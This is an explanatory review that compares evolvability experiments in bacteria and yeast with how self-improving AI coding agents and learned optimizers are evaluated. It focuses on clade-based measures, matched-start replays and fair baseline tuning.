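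A higher mutation rate does not explain the winners' success. In the eight final clones whose whole genomes the researchers sequenced, the winners' descendants had gained 16 mutations in total and the losers' 15. In the model of progress curves, the winners' advantage was therefore in h, the ease of further gains, and not in I, the quality of the improver. Both groups' mutations came from the same process, but the winners had better improvements still available to them. Biologists reasonably count this as evolvability. The distinction between h and I matters for a self-modifying AI system because an agent whose code is easy to improve could do well in a replay even with a mediocre improver.

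*Survivability Is More Fundamental Than Evolvability* points out that the replays by Woods and colleagues measured short-term fitness at the start and at the end, not success over the whole period. The winners and losers evolved in separate flasks, so the winners never risked extinction while they were behind, as they had in the original population. To measure long-term success, researchers could tag the two lineages, grow them together many times and count how often each survives.

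### Fitter organisms gain less

The winners started with lower fitness, which is one possible explanation for their larger gains. A beneficial mutation usually helps a fit organism less than an unfit one. Biologists call this diminishing-returns epistasis, where epistasis means that the effect of one mutation depends on which others are present.

Fitness gains in Lenski's bacterial populations have slowed greatly. According to Discover's *Lessons from a 28 Year-Long Evolutionary Experiment*, the bacteria were about 30% fitter than their ancestor after 2,000 generations and 80% fitter after 50,000. They gained 15 percentage points per thousand generations at first, and about one point per thousand after that. Wiser and colleagues found in 2013 that a power law, which keeps slowing but never reaches a ceiling, described the trend better than a curve that levels off. According to the experiment's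 website, The LTEE, a model with diminishing returns and competition between beneficial mutations produces a curve of the same form.

A slowdown in fitness gains does not by itself show that diminishing returns caused it. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) found that the fitness curve alone could barely distinguish between models, even ones in which mutations did not interact. Adding data on the number of mutations over time narrowed the possibilities considerably. The combined data were consistent with an early period of diminishing returns, followed by a long period in which the range of available benefits stayed the same.

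Experiments that start from many different organisms provide more direct evidence. *Meeting Report on Experimental Approaches to Evolution and Ecology Using Yeast* describes a comparison of yeast populations with closely related founders, which Kryazhimskiy and colleagues published in 2014. The populations all drew their beneficial mutations from a common pool, but those with fitter founders adapted significantly more slowly.

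A later study, *Genetic variation in adaptability and pleiotropy in budding yeast*, used 230 founders from a cross between two strains. The speed of adaptation was heritable, but the best model that added up the effects of individual genes explained at most about half of the heritable differences. The founder's fitness explained more. Persson, Stenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptation of the yeast gene knockout collection is near-perfectly predicted by fitness*, tracked over 18,000 populations, most of them missing a single gene. Starting fitness predicted their adaptation almost perfectly. Without measuring it, a researcher might conclude that a gene limits evolvability because losing it sped up adaptation, when the loss had mainly made the yeast less fit.

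Diminishing returns probably extend beyond yeast and bacteria. Reddy and Desai (2021), in *Global epistasis emerges from a generic model of a complex trait*, found that the pattern arises in a general model in which many mutations interact. Udekwu and Marx (2026), in *Does adaption require a complex symphony*, also describe it as a general trend, at least in the environment where selection took place.

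A direct comparison between an ancestor and its descendant is therefore biased against the descendant. One remedy is to measure how much organisms usually gain from each starting level. Suppose founders as fit as the ancestor usually gain 12 points in 500 generations, and every 10 points of extra starting fitness reduces this gain by 5. A descendant that starts 20 points above the ancestor should then gain 2 points. If it gains 5, that is less than the ancestor's 12 but 3 more than usual for its level. This calculation requires founders with a range of starting fitness, because with only two organisms, biologists cannot tell how much of the difference in gains is due to starting fitness.

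Starting fitness doesn't fully explain how much a population improves. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* describes one of Lenski's populations, Ara+1, that seems to have stalled. It improved less than any other between generations 40,000 and 60,000, even though it had the lowest fitness of all those measured and should have had the most room to improve.

Starting fitness alone also cannot explain the replays by Woods and colleagues. If the speed of adaptation depended only on current fitness, the winners would eventually reach the losers' starting fitness and then repeat the losers' progress with a delay. They could narrow the gap, but they would not be expected to overtake. The winners did overtake on average, so they must have had some other advantage, and the *spoT* experiments identify at least part of it. For the same reason, it would be more impressive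 if the descendants of a low-scoring AI agent overtook those of a high-scoring one than if they only gained more points.

### A gene that mutates ten thousand times as often

In the replays, both types had the same supply of mutations. In *Experimental evolution of evolvability* (2025), Barnett, Meister and Rainey set up an experiment in which that supply could change. They used *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium that can form a mat on the surface of a liquid by producing cellulose. Mutations can turn cellulose production on or off. A mat favors mutants that don't make cellulose, and those mutants use up the oxygen, which favors mat-formers again.

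Each lineage alternated between six days to evolve from the mat-forming type to the other and three days to evolve back. At every switch, the researchers picked a single colony of the required type to start the next round, so the change had to come from a new mutation each time. If a lineage had no such colony, it went extinct and a copy of a randomly chosen surviving lineage replaced it. There were four groups of eight lineages. This design selected for lineages that could produce the next type, although selection within each lineage still favoured fast-growing cells.

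One group died out. In two others, the successful lineages had lost the use of DNA repair genes, and their mutation rates rose 300-fold and 350-fold across the genome. In the fourth group, the overall mutation rate stayed the same, but one regulatory gene came to mutate extremely often and eventually accounted for 59% of all the switches.

The gene contains a sequence of seven DNA letters that the cell sometimes copies one time too many. Cells read genes in groups of three letters, so seven extra letters garble the rest of the gene and disable it, which turns cellulose production on. Removing the extra copy, or adding two more, restores the grouping and turns cellulose production off. Further copying errors become more likely as copies are added. Their rate was several hundred times the original with one extra copy and over 10,000 times with five. As this mechanism became common, extinctions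 fell from 26% per switch to 10%.

This arrangement built on 24 earlier mutations in the gene, each of which had caused a switch that was useful at the time. Several of them made the cell read the gene more actively, eventually 30 times as much as before, which made copying errors more likely.

These bacteria had mostly become ready for one recurring change, rather than better at evolving in general. The hypermutable gene makes it easier to switch between two states that the lineage has already visited dozens of times, and there is no obvious reason why it would help against, for example, an antibiotic.

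Barnett and colleagues did find some wider benefits. When they gave 32 lineages only 24 hours per switch and much smaller populations, the survivors soon averaged eight extra copies of the sequence, so the gene could adjust to a faster pace of change. Mutations elsewhere accompanied 21% of certain switches involving the repeated sequence, compared with 6% of those not involving it. Some of these mutations were beneficial, including a pair that together raised the fitness of mat-formers by about 40%. Barnett and colleagues suggest that bacteria that switch early have more time to adapt in other ways. But these benefits all appeared in the same two kinds of environment, with at most a change in how fast they alternated.

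Computer simulations suggest one way to get a more general ability to adapt. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, evolved logic circuits and RNA structures under goals that kept changing but were always made of the same subgoals. The evolved circuits and structures adapted quickly both to goals they had met before and to new combinations of the subgoals. This ability still depended on similarities between the old goals and the new ones. Similarly, an AI agent that practises on one benchmark may get faster at making the changes that benchmark rewards, and testing whether it has learned anything broader would require a different kind of task.

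*Historical contingency in the evolution of antibiotic resistance* examined strains of Lenski's bacteria that had spent 50,000 generations without antibiotics and had tended to lose some of their natural resistance. The study exposed them to four antibiotics to see how well they could evolve resistance again. A lineage's fitness in its usual environment and its ability to adapt to a new one can improve independently.

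### Selected trait or by-product

Biologists disagree about whether selection favours evolvability itself or whether evolvability changes as a side effect of other things. The main argument for a side effect is that natural selection favours traits that help an organism now, while evolvability helps its descendants later. A further problem is that a gene that makes useful mutations more likely can spread along with those mutations, but in sexual species recombination soon separates them. Wagner and Altenberg concluded that this kind of selection works only without recombination.

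Evolvability could also change in several ways without any selection for it. Michael Lynch argues that selection on genome structure is usually too weak to matter in multicellular organisms, whose long-term effective populations are below 10,000, so chance and mutation dominate. Diminishing returns could change it too, because selection for a larger trait value can reduce the effect of later mutations on that trait.

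Differences in evolvability that arise for other reasons can still decide which lineage survives. The winners' *topA* mutation was immediately useful, so it could have spread without any effect on later evolution. But their lineage would probably have lost to fitter competitors if it had not been able to adapt further. Woods and colleagues call this second-order selection.

Mutations that improve the capacity to evolve may be common as well. *Evolvability-enhancing mutations in the fitness landscapes of an RNA and a protein* (2023) looked for mutations that make later mutations more likely to help. According to a commentary, *Mutations that enhance evolvability may open doors to faster adaptation*, they were more common than expected by chance in data on thousands of variants of one protein and one RNA molecule. Simulated lineages that acquired them also reached higher fitness. This suggests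 that selection could act on differences in the capacity to evolve, though it does not show that selection favoured these mutations for their effect on later evolution.

Barnett's experiment is the strongest evidence that selection can build evolvability step by step. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* goes further and says it proved that evolvability is not just a by-product. That is right for this experiment, but the researchers designed it to eliminate lineages that could not switch. Barnett and colleagues call the conditions contrived and probably rare in nature, but they expect something similar in disease-causing bacteria, which have to keep changing to escape the immune system and carry many genes of this type. Pélabon and colleagues cite the experiment as an example of how to test such ideas, but say that nobody has convincingly shown direct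 selection for evolvability in the case of higher mutation rates under stress.

Researchers can measure evolvability without settling this dispute, but the dispute matters more to anyone who hopes to produce evolvability. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, favours parents with high coding scores, so any improvement in its ability to improve itself would be a by-product of coding skill. Choosing agents by how well their descendants perform would be closer to Barnett's method.

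### From bacteria to software

Four features of these experiments carry over to self-modifying AI systems. The first is that biologists keep frozen ancestors. A vial of frozen bacteria contains everything needed to start again, but an agent's saved code may not, because the agent also depends on its memory, tools and a particular version of a foundation model. If the provider replaces that version, a replay from the saved code starts with a different system.

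Replays also need replicates. When Woods and colleagues had sequenced only eight clones, they had found two *spoT* mutations, both in winners' descendants. Two mutations would fall in the same group by chance 43% of the time, so the pattern became convincing only after they checked all 40 clones. An AI system that has improved itself once provides a single replicate, however large the improvement.

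Conditions have to be the same for every replay. For bacteria, this means the same food, temperature and number of generations. For software, it means the same tasks, evaluator and computing budget, including what the agents use on failed attempts.

Comparisons also need to correct for differences in starting level. A bacterium's mutations happen in its own genome, so Woods and colleagues could not use a winner to produce mutations in a loser. But an AI improver can often edit another agent's code, so two improvers can be tested on the same starting agent.

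Biological mutations are not aimed at a particular need. Even Barnett's hypermutable gene changes regardless of whether the bacteria need to switch at that moment. An AI improver, however, writes changes to fix particular faults, so it can get better by diagnosing faults more accurately, without making more changes or working on code that is easier to change. It can also take notes in one replay and use them in the next, so each replay has to start with its own copy of the original memory. Even then, agents that use the same foundation model may keep proposing the same changes, so ten replays may contain fewer than ten independent attempts.

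## Judging an agent by the agents descended from it

Judging a self-modifying agent by the scores of the agents descended from it is the closest software equivalent of replaying evolution with frozen bacteria. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for better coding agents that works this way. The search builds on the Darwin Gödel Machine, which favours parents with high scores of their own. The new name refers to the biologist Julian Huxley and his notion of a clade, an ancestor and all its descendants.

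### How the Huxley-Gödel Machine works

The search starts with one agent and grows a tree of its descendants. At each step, it either expands an agent or evaluates one. To expand an agent, the search has it write a modified copy of its own code, which joins the tree as its child. To evaluate an agent, the search gives it one more coding task, which it passes or fails. Earlier systems immediately tested every new child on a batch of tasks, and kept testing it even if it failed the first nine tasks.

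The search expands an agent whenever N^0.6 is at least as large as the number of agents in the tree, where N is the number of evaluations so far. This allows about 16 agents after 100 evaluations and 55 after 800.

To decide which agent to expand, Wang and colleagues define clade metaproductivity (CMP). This is the expected score of the best agent in a clade at the end of the search:

CMP(a) = E[max U(a′)],

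where a′ ranges over a and all its descendants in the final tree, and U(a′) is the share of tasks that a′ can solve. The rest of the search could go many ways, and the expectation averages over them. An agent's CMP therefore depends on the search rules and the remaining budget as well as on the agent itself.

Wang and colleagues prove that anyone who knew the exact CMP of every agent could reproduce Schmidhuber's proof-based Gödel Machine. The result covers a restricted setting in which only the final agent's score matters, tests are repeatable, proofs use no resources and every modification uses the same amount. In that setting, the machine only chooses between a parent and its child, so knowing which of them would lead to the better final agent is enough. Nobody knows this during a real run, because most of the descendants don't exist yet.

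The search therefore estimates CMP by pooling the test results of the whole clade so far:

estimated CMP(a) = passes in the clade / (passes + failures in the clade).

The search uses Thompson sampling to choose which agent to expand. For each agent, it draws a random number from a beta distribution with parameters 1 + passes and 1 + failures, then expands the agent with the highest draw. The distribution covers the plausible pass rates given the results so far. It is wide for an agent whose clade has had few tests, so the search sometimes expands such an agent even when another has a higher estimate. As the budget runs down, the search multiplies both parameters by a growing factor, which narrows the distributions and concentrates the remaining expansions on the best clades.

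The search chooses which agent to evaluate in the same way, but counts only that agent's own results. Strong agents therefore get more tests and more weight in the pooled rate, which moves that rate from the clade's average towards the clade's maximum.

An invented family tree shows how this can change the choice of parent. Agents A and B each have two children, and every agent has attempted 20 tasks.

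| | Parent's passes | Children's passes | Parent's own rate | Pooled rate for the clade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 10 and 8 | 60% | 30/60 = 50% |
| B | 10 | 13 and 14 | 50% | 37/60 = 62% |

A search based on the parents' own scores would favor A, even though both of A's modifications made it worse. When the search uses the pooled results, B's draw beats A's about 90% of the time.

### How well an agent's own score predicts its descendants' success

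Wang and colleagues compared their own system with the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which always modifies the best agent found so far. They tested the systems on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of SWE-bench, and on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages.

After each search finished, the researchers found the highest score among each agent's descendants, excluding the agent itself. They then calculated how strongly this score correlated with the number the system uses to choose parents. For the two older systems, that number is the agent's own score. For the Huxley-Gödel Machine, it is the pooled rate, but the researchers excluded the branch containing the best descendant so that the result being predicted was not part of the prediction. The weighted correlations give more weight to predictions based on more tests.

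| System | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA (own score) | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (own score) | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine (pooled rate) | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

An agent's own score explained only about 8% to 20% of the variation in its best descendant's score. Wang and colleagues call this the metaproductivity-performance mismatch.

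The mismatch is probably real, but these numbers may exaggerate it. An agent's own score is noisy, which lowers the correlation. An agent that can solve half of all tasks will typically score between 34% and 66% on a sample of ten. The pooled rate is less noisy because it draws on more tests, and its advantage on SWE-bench is much smaller without the weighting. Each system also grew its own tree, so the rows do not compare two predictors on the same agents. Within a tree, an agent, its parent and its grandparent often share the same best descendant, so there are fewer independent cases than agents.

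The Huxley-Gödel Machine also found slightly better agents than the other two systems. All three began with the same agent and had a budget of 800 evaluations.

| System | SWE-bench score (start: 40.0%) | CPU-hours | Polyglot score (start: 20.3%) | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

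On SWE-bench, the new system's agent solved 34 tasks, compared with 32 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's. The time saving is much larger, but it is unclear how much of it comes from choosing better parents, because the new system also runs expansions and evaluations in parallel and can stop testing weak agents early. The experiments cost about $5,000 in total. In a larger run with 8,000 evaluations on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. The resulting agent also scored 40.1% on unseen tasks from a related benchmark, compared with 34.8% for its ancestor, so the first-order gain extended beyond the tasks used in the search.

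A similar mismatch occurs in other searches. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) describes AI agents that search for better algorithms for training language models. In each of 21 rounds, the search picked three algorithms as parents. In 11 of those rounds, the highest-scoring parent did not have the strongest descendant. Guessing at random would have been wrong in about 14 rounds, so the scores may have helped a little, but random guesses would do at least this well about one time in eight.

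*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) reanalyzed a run of the Darwin Gödel Machine and found no sign that better agents made better edits. For each extra point in the parent's score, the change in score from parent to child was 0.15 points lower, with a confidence interval from 0.35 lower to 0.02 higher. The analysis measured the parent's score on one half of the tasks and the change on the other. Otherwise, a parent that scored low by bad luck would seem to have produced a large improvement. Better agents may still have been better editors, since they had fewer easy faults left to fix, which could have hidden their skill.

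### Other reasons why descendants do well

CMP is a sensible guide for a search that only has to produce one good agent. It is a poorer measure of an agent's ability to make improvements, because a child inherits its parent's ability to do tasks. Suppose agent C and both of its children score 70%, while agent D scores 30% and both of its children score 50%. C has the higher pooled rate, even though its children score no higher than it does and D's children each score 20 points higher than D.

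In the SWE-bench experiment, the link between agents' ability to solve tasks and their ability to modify themselves was even looser. The agents used GPT-5 to write their modifications but the weaker GPT-5 mini to solve tasks, so a test score measured how well an agent's code worked with GPT-5 mini rather than with the model that wrote the modifications.

Subtracting the parent's score would correct for inherited skill, but the number of descendants matters too. Suppose two equally good parents have children whose true scores follow the same normal distribution, with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of 2 children will score about 53% on average, and the best of 20 about 59%. An agent can therefore appear more productive just because the search expanded it more often.

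This also makes the high correlations for the Huxley-Gödel Machine harder to interpret. A clade with a high pooled rate is expanded more often and so has more chances of a high maximum, which means the pooled rate partly causes the result it is used to predict. Liu and colleagues similarly caution in their survey that the productivity of a lineage depends on how the search allocated its effort.

*Predict Before You Modify* (2026) reports the average score of all descendants on the same ten tasks, including descendants that solve nothing. This average doesn't rise just because there are more descendants. Hyperagents' descendants solved an average of 17% of the tasks in the median run. The figure rose to 29.5% when a learned model that predicts the effects of changes guided the modifications.

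A descendant's success may be due to an agent between it and the ancestor being judged. If B's child is a much better editor than B, B gets credit for grandchildren that owe little to B. Credit can also go to the wrong branch. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the clade-based choice of parents, but sometimes shows an agent how a member of another lineage handled the same task. The resulting child counts as a descendant only of the agent whose code it modifies, even if the useful idea came from the other lineage.

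### Giving less credit for distant descendants

One way to reduce undeserved credit is to count distant descendants less. A simple depth-discounted descendant gain is

G(a) = Σ γ^(d−1) [U(a′) − U(a)] / Σ γ^(d−1),

where the sums run over all descendants a′ of a, d is the number of generations between them, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. When γ is 0.5, a grandchild counts half as much as a child.

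In two invented lines of descent, each with one child per generation, the scores are 50, 52, 54 and 74 in the first and 50, 60, 61 and 62 in the second. The average gain over the founder is 10 points in the first line and 11 in the second, so the founders look about equally good. With γ = 0.5, the averages become 5.7 and 10.6. The second founder now rates well above the first, which seems right, since it produced a 10-point improvement itself, while the founder's grandchild produced the big jump in the first line.

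In *Beyond the Node*, Lai, Lai and Liu (2026) search for programs that solve problems such as planning delivery routes. They pool evidence across clades, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine does, but apply depth discounting, which gives less weight to distant descendants because their results may have little to do with the ancestor.

But discounting also reduces the credit an agent gets for groundwork. An agent might first write better tools for analyzing its failures, which could leave its scores unchanged for several generations and then produce large gains. With a low γ, this agent would be rated poorly, and it isn't obvious how to choose γ without already knowing how long improvements take to raise scores.

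The remaining problem is that each agent starts from different code, which no value of γ can correct. Even a direct child's gain depends on how easy its parent was to improve. In the searches for route planners and training algorithms, a language model writes each program's successors, following the same search procedure every time. Some planners still have much better descendants than others because they are better starting points, like the eventual winners in the bacterial replays. A mismatch between an agent's score and its descendants' success can therefore appear even when no agent is better than another at making improvements.

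*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) accepts descendants' performance as a measure of how well an agent makes improvements, but only when the agents being compared start from matched conditions. The family tree from an ordinary search doesn't meet this requirement.

### Using descendants' results to revise the improver

Some newer systems use descendants' results to rewrite the improver as well as to choose parents. *MetaSkill-Evolve* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent two kinds of instructions, both stored as text. A task skill explains how to do the tasks, and a meta-skill explains how to improve the task skill. The meta-skill's five files cover how to diagnose a failure, find relevant past cases, decide how many new versions to write, propose a change and carry it out. The meta-skill guides the improver, and the foundation model, Gemma-4 31B, stays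 fixed.

The system rates a meta-skill m by the average gain of the K children it produces from a task skill s:

P(m | s) = E[(1/K) Σ (U(s′ₖ) − U(s))].

This "meta-productivity" avoids several weaknesses of CMP. It subtracts the parent's score, counts only direct children, and doesn't rise just because there are more of them. The system picks parents by a weighted sum of their score, meta-productivity and a bonus for rarely chosen branches.

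After every two rounds of changes to the task skill, the system revises the meta-skill. It writes a report of the latest descendants' diagnoses, outcomes and average gain that looks like the record of a failed task. The procedure that normally repairs the task skill then rewrites all five files of the meta-skill. The new files take effect without being tested against the old ones.

The table gives accuracy on held-out tasks. OfficeQA and SealQA are sets of questions that require documents or web searches, and ALFWorld is a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation.

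| Version | OfficeQA | SealQA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 31.8% | 29.2% | 92.3% |
| Fixed task skill | 36.1% | 29.4% | 90.4% |
| Task skill evolves, meta-skill fixed | 48.9% | 37.2% | 92.3% |
| Both evolve | 55.3% | 45.3% | 94.2% |

Wang, Yan and colleagues attribute the last step, a gain of 6.4 points on OfficeQA and 8.1 on SealQA, to the evolving meta-skill. However, the full system could also write up to three children at a time and borrow ideas from other branches. The version with a fixed meta-skill wrote only one child at a time and could not borrow ideas, so some of the gain may come from these differences.

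The ablations, which removed one component at a time, make the OfficeQA result look fragile. Without borrowing between branches, but with an evolving meta-skill, accuracy fell to 39.8%, nine points below the version with neither. In another experiment, the full system ran for six rounds instead of five, with three revisions of the meta-skill instead of two, and scored 48.9%, the same as with a fixed meta-skill. The SealQA gain held up better, at 44.1%.

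### Repeating the search with the old and new instructions

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Revision Consequences*, object that a branch's results depend on both its starting point and its meta-skill, and that adding branches doesn't separate the two effects because each branch starts somewhere different. Their method, Hindsight Meta-Experience Distillation (HMED), repeats part of the search to separate them.

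When the system proposes a revision of its meta-skill, it restores the task skills, history and task context from the start of the search attempt that prompted the revision. It then runs the search once with the old meta-skill and once with the new one, and repeats this comparison from one other starting point. If the new meta-skill produces larger gains on average, the system adopts it. Either way, it writes a short record of the revision and its effects, which later revisions can draw on.

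This small matched-start comparison often contradicted the branch results. In 15 of the 33 ALFWorld cases where both methods gave a clear result, they disagreed about whether a revision had helped. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, they disagreed in 18 of 24. By the standard of these comparisons, a branch's results were very weak evidence of whether the latest revision was an improvement.

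The comparisons are noisy, which could explain some of the disagreement. In the first comparison of a run that Feng and colleagues trace in detail, the new meta-skill raised the score from 0.80 to 0.84 at one starting point, while the old one did not raise it. At the other starting point, neither raised the score. Each search lasted only two steps, and the system adopted the revision because of that single 0.04 gain.

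HMED had the highest average score in all six combinations of two foundation models and three benchmarks. With Qwen3-32B on ALFWorld, it reached 54.1%, compared with 51.5% for MetaSkill-Evolve and 49.3% for SkillEvolver, which revises only task skills. In the ablations, the records seemed to matter more than the choice of which revisions to keep. When the system still ran the comparisons but didn't pass the records on, it scored 49.3%, the same as SkillEvolver. With records that contained only the outcomes, it scored 51.5%.

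In another experiment, they removed inherited task skill by resetting each system's task skills to their initial state while keeping its final meta-skill frozen. They then ran one new round of search on different tasks and tested the resulting task skills on a further set of tasks.

| Foundation model | Fixed task skill | SkillEvolver | MetaSkill-Evolve | HMED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 43.3% | 42.5% | 49.3% | 50.4% |
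| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 70.2% | 73.1% | 76.1% | 76.7% |

The two systems with evolved meta-skills did better than SkillEvolver with both models, and their advantage can't come from task skills accumulated earlier. But HMED's lead over MetaSkill-Evolve is only about one point or less, so the more careful comparisons may not have produced a better improver. The experiment also doesn't establish a second-order gain, because it didn't compare each evolved meta-skill with the one the same system began with. SkillEvolver is a different system and may have been a weaker improver from the start.

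## What the evaluation of learned learning algorithms teaches

Feng and colleagues tested how well each system could learn from a fresh start by resetting its task skills and keeping only its evolved instructions. Researchers in meta-learning, the study of systems that learn how to learn, have made similar comparisons for years. They have a computer produce a learning algorithm, freeze the algorithm, and use it to train new neural networks from random starting weights. Matching the starting points is easy because a rival algorithm can train the same networks from the same weights. Even so, some of these comparisons have been misleading, for reasons that also apply to tests of self-modifying agents.

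### Two nested loops

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures its errors. At each step, an optimizer reads the gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and changes the weights accordingly. The simplest optimizer moves each weight against its gradient, by an amount that depends on a setting called the learning rate. Adam, a popular hand-designed optimizer, also uses running averages of past gradients. A learned optimizer replaces the handwritten formula with a small neural network:

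φₜ₊₁ = φₜ − U(gₜ; θ).

Here φ stands for the weights of the network in training, g for the gradient, U for the update that the learned optimizer computes, and θ for the optimizer's own weights. Repeating this step is the inner loop, which learns a task. An outer loop changes θ so that the inner loop learns better, for example by minimizing

L(θ) = average over many tasks of ℓ(φ_N),

where ℓ(φ_N) is the loss after N steps.

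In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) built an unusually large system of this kind. Their outer loop made small random changes to θ, trained networks with the altered optimizers, and shifted θ towards the changes that gave lower final losses. This method, called evolution strategies, stayed the same throughout. The outer loop ran for about four weeks and used around 4,000 TPU-months of computation (a TPU is a Google AI chip). The tasks included training image classifiers, language models and other learned optimizers.

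An outer loop produces a learner, so the natural way to test it is to plot the learner's learning curve on new tasks. A single score can mislead. VeLO takes the planned number of steps as an input and often lowers the loss sharply just before the end, so it looks worse when checked halfway. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) trained a learning rule for reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards by trial and error. In Acrobot, a task that requires building up momentum to reach a goal, the five agents using this rule had almost never succeeded after 500,000 steps, but four of them had learned to reach the goal by 4 million steps.

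### New kinds of tasks and longer runs

VeLO beat Adam on all 83 small tasks in a benchmark, even though Adam had the best of 15 learning rates for each task. On about half of the tasks, Adam needed more than 40,000 steps to reach the loss that VeLO reached in 10,000.

Those tasks resembled the ones in the outer loop, and VeLO did less well on tasks that didn't. The outer loop had used runs of at most 200,000 steps. When VeLO trained a network to predict the energies of crystals, it did better in 46,000 steps than a tuned baseline did in 184,000. In runs of 200,000 steps or more, it fell behind the baseline and also did worse than in its own shorter runs. VeLO also lagged on models with more than about 500 million weights. On a language model with 8 billion weights, it was unstable and did worse than an untuned hand-designed optimizer.

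A learned algorithm may work on new tasks of a familiar kind but not on new kinds of tasks. Gaspard's outer loop used 16 games whose rules came from random neural networks. On four new games from the same generator, the learned rule closed an average of 96% of the gap between random play and DQN, a hand-designed algorithm. On six games designed by people, it closed only 19% to 65% of the gap between its own untrained version and DQN.

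In *disco rl*, published in *Nature*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) took more care with this distinction when they tested their learned rule for reinforcement learning. Many agents share one network that determines how they learn, and the outer loop adjusts this network to improve their performance. The first version, Disco57, was learned from 57 Atari games, and the researchers tested it on two other collections, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added these collections to the outer loop to produce Disco103. Since the two collections were no longer held out, they tested the new version on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban instead. They report that their rules matched or beat the best existing algorithms on a number of benchmarks, and also worked for agents much larger than those in the outer loop.

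The advantage seems to depend on the conditions. Gaspard tested Disco103 on six tasks, using much smaller networks and shorter runs than Oh and colleagues did, and the game's memory instead of images as input. It scored higher than DQN on two tasks and lower on four. Because the conditions differed, this doesn't contradict the results of Oh and colleagues, but it is a reason not to assume that the rule is better everywhere.

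Another way to test a learner is to change the task partway through. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) reversed the controls of the game Breakout during training. Over 18 runs, the average score of agents using the Disco rule fell from 9.8 before the change to 8.8 at the end, while the average for agents using PPO, a common hand-designed algorithm, rose from 5.1 to 5.3. The Disco agents' higher final score is not evidence that they adapted better, because they were already ahead before the change.

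In the same paper, a small task and a larger one gave opposite results. After the controls were reversed in an 8×8 grid world, a version of the Disco rule without its auxiliary part did slightly better than the full rule over the whole run. In a 16×16 grid, it did much worse. A researcher who had tested only the small grid might have removed a useful part.

### Equal tuning for the baseline

Hand-designed optimizers usually work best when someone tunes their settings for each task, so a learned optimizer can appear to win because its competitor was poorly tuned. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020) measured how much this matters for a learned optimizer that came before VeLO in *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*. The table shows normalized losses on 100 new tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks. Lower is better, and a trial is one training run with one choice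 of settings.

| Optimizer | Trials per task | Mean loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned optimizer | 1 | 0.113 | 0.029 |
| Adam, same learning rate for every task | 1 | 0.262 | 0.093 |
| Adam, learning rate tuned for each task | 14 | 0.152 | 0.063 |
| NAdamW, settings from a prepared list | 10 | 0.086 | 0.039 |
| NAdamW, settings from a prepared list | 100 | 0.047 | 0.031 |

The learned optimizer's mean loss was less than half that of Adam with one fixed learning rate, but more than twice that of NAdamW, a relative of Adam, after 100 trials. Its median loss was still slightly lower than NAdamW's, which suggests that it did well on most tasks and badly on a few. Each comparison is informative, but reporting only the comparison with Adam would have given a very flattering picture.

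A narrow choice of competitors can have the same effect. Metz, Harrison and colleagues compared VeLO with Adam on six larger workloads from MLCommons, an industry group that runs benchmarks. They gave Adam 20 trials per workload, and VeLO matched or beat it on five of the six. Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, independently tested VeLO on four MLCommons workloads against five hand-designed optimizers with default settings. They measured how long each optimizer took to reach a set performance target on each workload.

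On the training data, Adam reached all four targets within the time limit and VeLO reached one. On validation data, which the networks had not trained on, VeLO reached three targets and Adam reached one. Rezk and colleagues suggest that VeLO did better there partly because its steps take longer, so it completed fewer of them. Fewer steps can help on workloads where too much training hurts performance on new data.

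VeLO tends to lower the loss late in a run, which puts it at a disadvantage when optimizers are judged on how quickly they reach a target. So Rezk and colleagues also ran it with a planned length of only 75% of the steps that fitted into the time limit. It still reached just one training target, on a different workload. They concluded that the planned length is an important setting that people have to tune, contrary to the claim by VeLO's designers that it has no such settings.

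Tuning helps some algorithms more than others. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) reports tuning the learning rate and one other setting for Disco103, a learned algorithm, and MAPPO, a hand-designed algorithm for groups of agents. The researchers chose settings on one set of trials and checked them on another. Tuning improved MAPPO's results by 0.06 in one environment and 0.12 in the other, though the second estimate is very uncertain. Disco103 gained less than 0.02 in both. Comparing the two algorithms at their default settings would therefore probably have favored Disco103.

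The AlgoPerf competition for training algorithms has rules for tuning. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the first competition, which had 18 entries and eight main workloads. In one division, each entry gets five trials per workload, with settings from a range that its designers must specify in advance for all workloads. In the other, any time an entry spends on tuning counts as training time.

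Distributed Shampoo won the first division and trained networks about 28% faster on average than the baseline. Schedule-Free AdamW won the second and was the only entry to beat that division's baseline, training about 8% faster. Both winners are hand-designed. Their advantages are much smaller than the fourfold speedups VeLO achieved on its own benchmark, although the baselines and workloads differ.

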